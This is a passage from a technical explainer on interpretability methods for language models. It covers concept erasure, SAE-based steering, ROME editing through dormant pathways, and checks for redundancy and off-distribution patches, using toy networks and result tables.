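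To stop this, Belrose and colleagues erased the concept at every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the erasures in order, each on states already changed by the earlier ones, because erasures fitted separately may not work together. They measured how many bits the model needed to encode each byte of text; more bits mean worse predictions.

| | LLaMA-7B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
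| no intervention | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| random directions removed at every layer | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| part of speech removed with LEACE | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| part of speech removed with SAL, an older method | 3.24 | 4.69 |
| predicting from word frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues point out that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech. The LEACE figures may be overestimates too. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than a model that ignores context and predicts from word frequencies. Lost information can't fully explain this, because a model without any context could still predict from word frequencies. Some of the damage probably comes from giving later layers states that never occurred in training.

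Erasure can therefore mislead whether or not the output changes. The output may stay the same because the network used a surviving copy of the concept or because backup heads compensated for the loss. If the output does change, the cause may be something other than the missing concept. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that every technique it tested had a trade-off between removing all of a concept and leaving everything else unchanged. Interventions that change a concept to another value were more complete and more reliable than those that remove it, which is a reason to prefer a swap where possible.

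Weakening a direction, unlike erasing it, leaves its information available to a new classifier. If a researcher divides the value along v by ten, the classifier can multiply its weight on v by ten and lose no accuracy. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) confirmed this for a method that shrinks directions without deleting them, with probe accuracy at 89.3% before and after. The network's later layers keep their original weights, so the same change could still alter the network's behaviour.

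### Steering shows what a direction can do

Steering adds αv to the state, so to first order the output changes by α(w·v), where w is again the gradient of the output measure. In patching, α is the difference along v between two real inputs, whereas in steering the researcher chooses it. Steering therefore shows whether the output responds to v, but not whether the network ever moves along v by itself.

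By definition, adding a dormant direction changes a model's output. If adding a direction makes a model write more favourable film reviews, for example, later layers must respond to that direction. But the model might represent favourable sentiment along a different direction when it reads a review.

Work on sparse autoencoders gives evidence that how well a direction detects a concept is separate from how well it steers a model towards that concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a model's state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and its activation measures how strongly it is present. A researcher can steer the model by raising that activation.

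Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens its direction would promote most if the model's final matrix were applied to it directly. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much a large increase in the feature raises the probability of a listed token after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

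Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Those in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but moderate steering with it had no clear effect. A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

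The two scores don't show whether the network uses a feature. Strong steering with the "primary" feature made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers evidently use that feature as information about the text so far, not as an instruction to write "primary". The hair feature has an input score of 0 only because the tokens that activate it aren't the ones it promotes. We would expect this of a feature that is active just before the word "hair", so the score doesn't show that the feature is dormant.

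The output score is a good way to choose which features to steer with. Keeping only features with a score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled how often the generated text contained the listed tokens, while discarding the same number at random didn't help. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, Arad and colleagues report that their filtered features gave a two- to threefold improvement over scores published earlier by the benchmark's creators. Their own rerun without filtering also scored higher than the published figures. Compared with that rerun, filtering improved scores by a factor of about 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other.

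*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour were not the best ones for producing it.

### Editing a fact where the model doesn't store it

ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a fact by editing the down-projection of one MLP layer. It replaces W_out with

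W_out + abᵀ

which is a rank-one change. For neuron activations h, the layer then adds an extra (b·h)a to the residual stream. The vector b responds to the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and a pushes the model towards the new answer, such as Rome. ROME chooses the two so that the edit has the desired effect on the subject and changes the layer's output on other text as little as possible.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fact should be edited in the layer that stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could recall, and located each one by causal tracing, the noise-based form of denoising. They then edited each fact at various layers and computed a rewrite score, the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest rise possible.

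The average editing score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The layer where tracing located a fact made almost no difference to the score. At layer 6, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13, and at most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

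Because nearly all ROME edits succeeded, tracing had little variation left to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failures at the last layer. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained less of the variation in these tests, 58.5% on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit can override information from other layers, so many layers could store a fact even though only some do.

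Makelov and colleagues propose a mechanism for this override. They start from directional ablation inside an MLP layer, which replaces the hidden activation h with h − (v·h)v, where v can have any length. This changes the layer's output by −(v·h)W_out v. Adding the rank-one matrix abᵀ to W_out, with a = −W_out v and b = v, changes the output in the same way.

Matching a given ROME edit is harder, because a single v has to do the work of both a and b. The best approximation has the form

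v = αW_out⁺a + u

where W_out⁺a is the shortest vector that W_out maps to a, α is a positive number, and u lies in the null space of W_out. Since W_out u = 0, the layer still writes along a whatever u is. But u changes v·h, and so determines how strongly the intervention responds to each input. Makelov and colleagues choose α and u to match the response of the original edit as closely as possible.

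They computed these approximations for ROME edits to GPT-2 XL. From layer 20 to layer 35, the approximations closely matched the edits in rewrite score and in how much they changed the layer's output overall. The team then removed u from each v, and every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

Removing u leaves W_out v the same, so the intervention could still write the vector that produces the new answer. But it no longer responded to the subject, because that response came from the part of the neuron activations in the null space of W_out, which the unedited layer never passes on. The dispute about rescaling a shortened vector therefore matters less here than in the name task, although a vector fitted to the row space from the start might have scored somewhat higher.

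This explains how an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. The neurons must distinguish the Eiffel Tower from other subjects, and later layers must respond to a, but the layer needn't have contributed to the original answer. In the three-unit network, changing the output weights from (0, 2, 1) to (4, 2, 1) connects a unit that previously had no effect, so an input of 1 produces 5 instead of 1.

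Conversely, any patch along one direction, including the factual recall patches that depended on the null space, has a corresponding rank-one edit with the same effect at the patched token. The edit also applies at every other token, but Makelov and colleagues found that this hardly changed the model's predictions.

An edit that works through a dormant pathway is fine if the goal is only to make the model answer "Rome", but its success isn't evidence that the layer stored the fact. The dormant-pathway explanation is better supported for some layers than for others, because the close agreement begins only at layer 20 and doesn't cover the early layers where editors usually apply ROME. The models also differ, since Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and Hase and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-J.

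## Tests that separate use, dormancy and redundancy

An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, and ablating a component the network uses can have no effect because a backup takes over. Both measurements are correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that the layer stores the fact or that the network doesn't use the component. Researchers can tell such cases apart with further interventions, most of which take little compute, but each test fails in some circumstances. A network with four hidden units is enough to show what the main tests detect and miss.

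### A network with a dormant pathway and a duplicate

The network takes an input x of 0 or 1 and computes the hidden state (x, 0, x, x). Its output is

output = 2h₂ + max(h₃, h₄)

In ordinary runs the output equals x. Units 3 and 4 carry the signal, and either one is enough. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. Unit 2 is dormant, since it is always 0 but would change the output if its value changed. Units 1 and 2 form one component, like an MLP layer that a model doesn't use for the task.

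The clean run has x = 1 and the corrupted run has x = 0. Denoising works if it raises the corrupted run's output from 0 to 1, and noising works if it lowers the clean run's output from 1 to 0.

| What the patch copies | State after denoising | Output | State after noising | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unit 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| units 3 and 4 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
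| the direction (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 | (½, ½, 0, 0) | 1 | (½, −½, 1, 1) | 0 |
| units 1 and 2, the whole component | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| unit 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1 |

Patching unit 3 works only when denoising, which shows that it has a duplicate. Patching the mixture of units 1 and 2 works when noising and when denoising, so a researcher who required a direction to pass both tests would accept the mixture and reject unit 3, which the network uses. Running both tests on a direction therefore exposes redundancy but not a dormant pathway. Patching the component that contains the mixture does expose the pathway, because it has no effect in either test.

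### Comparing a direction with its component

To run this comparison, a researcher repeats the patch with the same prompts and output measure but copies the whole component instead of only the direction. If patching the direction has an effect and patching the component has none, the component's ordinary output doesn't carry the signal to the rest of the network. This result first made researchers suspicious of the direction in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 Small.

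The result depends on what counts as the component. If all four units count as one component, copying the whole state and using the mixture both change the output by 1, so nothing looks wrong. This is a problem for the residual stream, which has no natural smaller parts and contains everything the model has computed so far at that position.

The comparison also fails if two parts that the network uses cancel each other. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) constructs a network with the output h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, where h₁ and h₂ are equal on every input. The base state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ from the source into the base gives the state (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1, the same as the source run, while copying both h₁ and h₂ leaves the output at 1.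 These results look like those of a dormant pathway, although both units vary with the input and the output depends on both.

Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, because two rows of a weight matrix would have to be multiples of each other. They allow that it could arise when the inputs vary in only a few dimensions. To settle a suspected case, a researcher could look at what produces the two units. If separate attention heads produce them, ablating one head would stop the units from cancelling, which is a reason to treat them as two real parts.

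### A three-step check for learned directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn the comparison into a routine for reporting learned effects. Their reference, G*, is the effect of copying the whole state at the same site, or the effect that this copy adds when the researcher also copies one other region of the same layer, whichever is larger. The steps are:

1. Measure G*, with a confidence interval.
2. Divide the learned direction's effect by G*. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
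3. If the direction clearly has a positive effect but G* isn't clearly above zero, don't take the effect as evidence that the network uses the site. If the direction's effect also clearly exceeds G*, the site is "off-route".

In every case, they also repeat the learned patch with the later attention patterns frozen at their values from the base run. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per prompt pair and needs no gradients.

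The table shows the results of applying it to Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects given as multiples of T, the effect of replacing the whole prompt. Three of the sites come from the movie review with "sweet" and "cherished". The site at "very" comes from a different prompt, which ends "and I felt very".

| Site | Learned direction | G* | Ratio | Learned direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
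| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 0.006 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 0.43 |

At "sweet", the direction moves the answer about as much as the whole state does (the interval for the ratio is 0.90 to 1.04). At "cherished", most of the effect is excess that depends on attention. At "very", the direction moves the answer by half of T, although copying the whole state there does almost nothing. Freezing attention barely reduces this effect. This off-route effect is unusually large, but it shows that researchers can't find such sites by freezing attention alone.

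A ratio near 1 doesn't rule out a dormant pathway, since the mixture in the four-unit network has a ratio of exactly 1 if the site is the whole hidden state. A ratio below 1 isn't enough to show that there is one, because G* may include a contribution from another region that the learned patch didn't have.

Their test sets for these examples also include every pair in both orders, so the averages combine denoising with noising. Unit 3 in the four-unit network would score ½, the average of 1 and 0. A unit that always supplied half of the output would get the same score. Anyone looking for redundancy should therefore report the denoising and noising scores separately.

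### Removing the part that nothing reads

In the null-space test, the researcher splits a direction in an MLP layer into its null-space and row-space parts. The researcher then patches along only the row-space part, rescaled to length 1, and checks how much of the effect remains.

If the effect survives, it doesn't depend on variation that the layer never passes on. If it collapses, the direction is either a dormant mixture or one of two parts that cancel. In the four-unit network, the row-space part of the mixture is unit 2, and patching unit 2 does nothing. Patching the row-space part also does nothing in Grant and colleagues' cancelling example, because the weights respond to h₁ and h₂ only along (1, −1)/√2, where every natural state has a value of 0. The null-space test and the comparison with the whole component therefore fail on the same case, so agreement between them doesn't rule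 out cancellation.

The test needs a known null space. For MLP neurons, this is the null space of W_out, but in the residual stream it depends on which later components the researcher counts as readers. A direction that later layers read can also have no effect, for example because a neuron stays switched off.

To cover such cases, Grant and colleagues define a behavioural null space, the set of changes that leave the output the same for every state in a chosen set. The definition is useful but gives no simple projection. In the four-unit network, lowering unit 3 never changes the output but raising it does, so the behavioural null space contains the lowering but not its opposite.

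### Spread and sources

Makelov and colleagues also recommend comparing how much natural states vary along the two parts of a direction. In a dormant mixture, they should vary a lot between inputs along the null-space part and very little along the row-space part. Units 1 and 2 fit this pattern, since one ranges from 0 to 1 and the other stays at 0.

A narrow spread doesn't prove that a direction is dormant, because the rest of the network may be very sensitive to small changes along it. If the output weight on a unit were 200, a spread of 0.005 would move the output by 1. The spread is informative only together with the output's sensitivity along the same direction. Patching along the row-space part measures their combined effect.

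A researcher can also find which earlier components write to the direction in the residual stream by taking the dot product of each component's output with it. For name position in GPT-2 Small, this check identified the S-Inhibition heads.

But a dormant mixture also has sources, because any component that writes to the mixture's disconnected part contributes to the dot product with the whole direction. In the four-unit network, the input contributes x/√2 along the mixture, all of it through unit 1. The researcher should therefore measure what each component writes to the part that later layers read, then ablate the apparent source and check that both the direction's value and the output change. Contributions are harder to separate inside an MLP layer, because the nonlinearity means they no longer add up.

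### Controls for the search

A random direction is an easy control to beat. Because the effects of perpendicular directions add up to first order, a random direction in D dimensions has on average 1/D of the effect of the whole state, or about 0.13% in GPT-2 Small's residual stream. Nearly any successful search will do better, whether it finds a direction that the network uses or a dormant mixture. A random direction also usually moves the state much less than a learned one, so a fairer control scales the random change to the same size. Even then, beating the control shows only that the output responds to the learned direction in particular, which is also true of a dormant direction.

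A harder control is to run the same search in a layer with random weights, and the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small failed it. Failing this control removes a reason to believe in a pathway but does not show that the pathway is unused, because the trained layer may still carry the signal.

Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that these baselines apply to a whole network, and that control tasks with arbitrary labels apply to a whole task. Neither measures what the trained network sends through a particular site, so they prefer copying the whole state at that site.

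Testing on held-out data identifies directions that work only on their training prompts. The new prompts should differ in any details the direction might have been fitted to, such as names, templates or individual facts. A direction that fails on them provides little evidence about how the network handles the task. Even if a direction works on the new prompts, it may depend on a dormant pathway, as the mixture in the four-unit network does for every input the network accepts.

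### Removing several parts at once

In the four-unit network, noising unit 3 or unit 4 alone does not change the output, but noising both lowers it to 0. To test for redundancy, a researcher measures the loss from removing each part separately, then removes the parts together and compares the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses. A larger joint loss suggests that the parts compensate for one another.

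Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised head 10.2, one of the backup heads in GPT-2 Small's name task. This lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model, but by 0.31 when the three Name Mover heads were already noised. A researcher who tested heads one at a time would probably have dropped head 10.2 from the circuit.

Choosing which parts to remove together is hard because there are many combinations. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Good candidates include heads that seem to do the same job, and parts that restore the behavior when denoised but don't break it when noised. Neither rule finds everything, since both denoising and noising can miss parts when any two of three are enough to produce the behavior.

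Larger groups are also harder to interpret, because some parts change from helping to harming, as the heads outside the name circuit do. The joint loss therefore can't be divided among the group's members without further experiments.

### Holding later parts fixed

Joint removal can't distinguish a duplicate from a backup, but holding later components at their ordinary values during the ablation can, because only a backup has to respond to the damage. If the ablation still has no effect, the ablated part may have a duplicate or be unused, or another component may have taken over, as seems to have happened in Pythia-1B.

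Freezing attention is a special case that holds only the attention patterns fixed. Later heads still receive the changed information, but it can't change which positions they attend to. If a patch's effect disappears when attention is frozen, the patch worked by changing where those heads attend.

This doesn't make the effect artificial. In the name task, the position signal normally works by changing where the Name Mover heads attend, so freezing their attention should remove most of a direction's effect even if the model really uses that direction. But if freezing removes most of a direction's effect and little of the effect of copying the whole state, the direction works through a route that the ordinary signal at that site mostly doesn't take.

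### Following one path

An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the changed value. In path patching, the researcher sends the changed value to one chosen component and gives all the others the original value.

Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to separate two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, while B also takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching just the direct path from A to C has an effect only in the second arrangement.

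Path patching can also reveal effects that cancel. In the backup network with the output m + b, setting m to 0 left the output at 1. If only the direct path to the output receives the 0, the output falls to 0. If only the backup unit receives it, the backup turns on while m still contributes, and the output rises to 2. The two paths have effects of −1 and +1, which add up to 0 in an ordinary ablation.

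Path patching can't rule out a dormant pathway, because such a pathway can join the ordinary route further on. The MLP direction in GPT-2 Small makes the layer write along the direction that the Name Mover heads respond to, so path patching from the layer to those heads should show a strong connection, much as it would for the real signal. The dormant pathway differs from the ordinary one at an earlier step, in whether the layer ever sends that signal by itself. Path patching also misses duplicates, since noising the path from one leaves the other intact.

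Showing that a path is important also does not show what information it carries. To test that, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest replacing the path's value with one from a prompt that shares only the information the path is thought to carry. In their invented circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize", a researcher could replace the value on the path from "Nobel" through the attention head with one from a prompt that has "Nobel" followed by a random word. If the model still completes the phrase, the path needed to carry only "Nobel". This is essentially causal scrubbing, a method for testing whole hypotheses about a circuit.

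### Departures from natural states

Many of these interventions put the network in a state that no input would produce. Grant and colleagues prove that if the natural states fill a convex region, patching individual coordinates can produce a state outside it, unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. For example, if the states fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre.

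Grant and colleagues found that three common methods produce states that depart from a network's natural ones. The methods were adding a difference of means and reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder, both in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the version of distributed alignment search that Wu and colleagues had applied to Alpaca. They measured the departures with the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance one would have to move one set of states to turn it into another. With all three methods, the changed states were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural states was. They stress that this doesn't make conclusions drawn with these methods wrong.

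They call a departure harmless if it can't affect the claim under test. A change in the null space of a weight matrix is harmless to a claim about the matrix's output but not to a claim about what each neuron contributes to that output. A departure outside any weight matrix's null space can also be harmless, for example when a patch gives a value an unusual size but later layers use only its sign.

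A pernicious departure activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states but influences behaviour under the intervention. In one example, a network assigns an input to class A if its score is positive. Two natural A states score 0.25 and 0.5, and two natural B states score 0. Adding the difference between the class means to the B states gives scores of 0.5 and 0.25, so the network assigns both to class A. But the 0.5 comes entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive on all four natural states.

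Grant and colleagues write that the patch crosses the boundary only by activating this unit, but by their numbers that is true of only one of the two B states. The other reaches 0.25 through a unit that a natural A state also uses. They also report, as confirmation, that moving the patched state to the nearest point between the natural A states removes the effect. However, this removes the effect for both B states, because the nearest point in each case is the average of the two A states, which scores 0. Projecting onto natural-looking states can therefore reject a patch that works through an ordinary unit.

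A departure may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extension of the same network, a separate context value favours a third class, C. After the patch to one of the B states, C wins once the context value exceeds 0.75, rather than the 1.25 needed without the patch. A researcher who tested only context values below 0.75 would notice nothing unusual.

### Checking whether a departure is harmless

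For claims about the network's output, Grant and colleagues propose a practical test:

1. Find the natural states of the intended class that lie nearest to the patched state, and fit a flat surface to them.
2. Subtract the closest point on the surface from the patched state. What remains is the departure.
3. Add the departure to many natural states. If the output never changes by more than a small tolerance, call the departure harmless.

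They warn that the test is approximate and can miss changes that appear only in other contexts. It can also fail in every context, as it does in the four-unit network. Denoising along the mixture gives (½, ½, 0, 0), and the only natural state with x = 1 is (1, 0, 1, 1), so the departure is (−½, ½, −1, −1). Adding it to either natural state raises the output by 1 through unit 2 and lowers it by 1 through units 3 and 4. The output stays the same, so the dormant pathway counts as harmless. If the researcher applies the test to units 1 and 2 alone, the departure is (−½, ½), which raises the output by 1, so the pathway counts as harmful. As in the three-step check, the result depends on whether the researcher examines the component or the whole state.

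Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent departures by training the search to keep patched states close to natural states with the same feature values. On an artificial task with ten classes, this reduced the earth mover's distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also transferred better to classes with different spacing. Across 30 trained alignments, the distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on held-out classes. But the 30 alignments came from three training objectives, so part of the relationship may reflect other differences between them. In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty reduced the distance without lowering accuracy, but Grant and colleagues did not test whether it improved transfer there.

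### Why small changes aren't always safe

Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a patch along one direction never moves the state further than copying the whole state would, so a limit on distance is not enough to decide which patches to trust. In the four-unit network, the mixture moves the first component by 0.71, while the natural difference between the two states is 1, so a limit based on natural differences would accept the patch.

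Measuring the distance from the nearest natural state doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the output weight on unit 2 is 200 instead of 2. A patch along roughly (0.99999, 0.005) in the first component then moves unit 2 by 0.005, which changes the output by 1. The patched component is still only 0.005 from (1, 0), its natural state whenever x = 1. In a real network, a distance limit strict enough to exclude this patch would probably exclude ordinary variation too.

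A distance measures the size of a movement, not how sensitive the output is to it. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that, with their method, smaller departures reduce the risk of hidden pathways but don't eliminate it. In this example, copying the whole component still exposes the pathway because it leaves unit 2 at 0.

### Reading the results together

The table gives the reading that each pattern supports, for the prompts tested, and what it leaves open.

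| Pattern of results | Reading it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A direction works both ways, its whole component does too, the effect survives removal of the null-space part, and known components write to the part that later layers read | The network uses the direction | Other directions may explain the behaviour equally well |
| A direction works both ways, but its whole component has no effect, and the effect collapses without the null-space part | A dormant pathway | Two used parts may cancel |
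| A direction has a larger effect than its whole component, which also has an effect | The component carries some of the signal | The excess may come from the training objective, and the direction may not be the one the network uses |
| A part works when denoising but not when noising, and noising it together with another part breaks the behaviour | Redundancy | The other part may be a duplicate or a backup |
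| An ablation does nothing until the researcher holds later parts fixed | Self-repair | Later parts may be replacing the signal or merely opposing it less |
| A part works when noising but not when denoising | The part matters only together with others | Which other parts it needs |
| An effect disappears when attention is frozen | The patch redirects later heads | The network may do the same in ordinary runs |
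| A search succeeds equally well in a layer with random weights | Its success isn't evidence of learning in that layer | The trained layer may still carry the signal |
| A direction works only on its training prompts | Overfitting | Whether the network uses the component at all |
| Neither a direction nor its whole component has any effect in either procedure | No detectable use on these prompts | Three or more parts may share the signal, or the prompts may not differ in the relevant feature |
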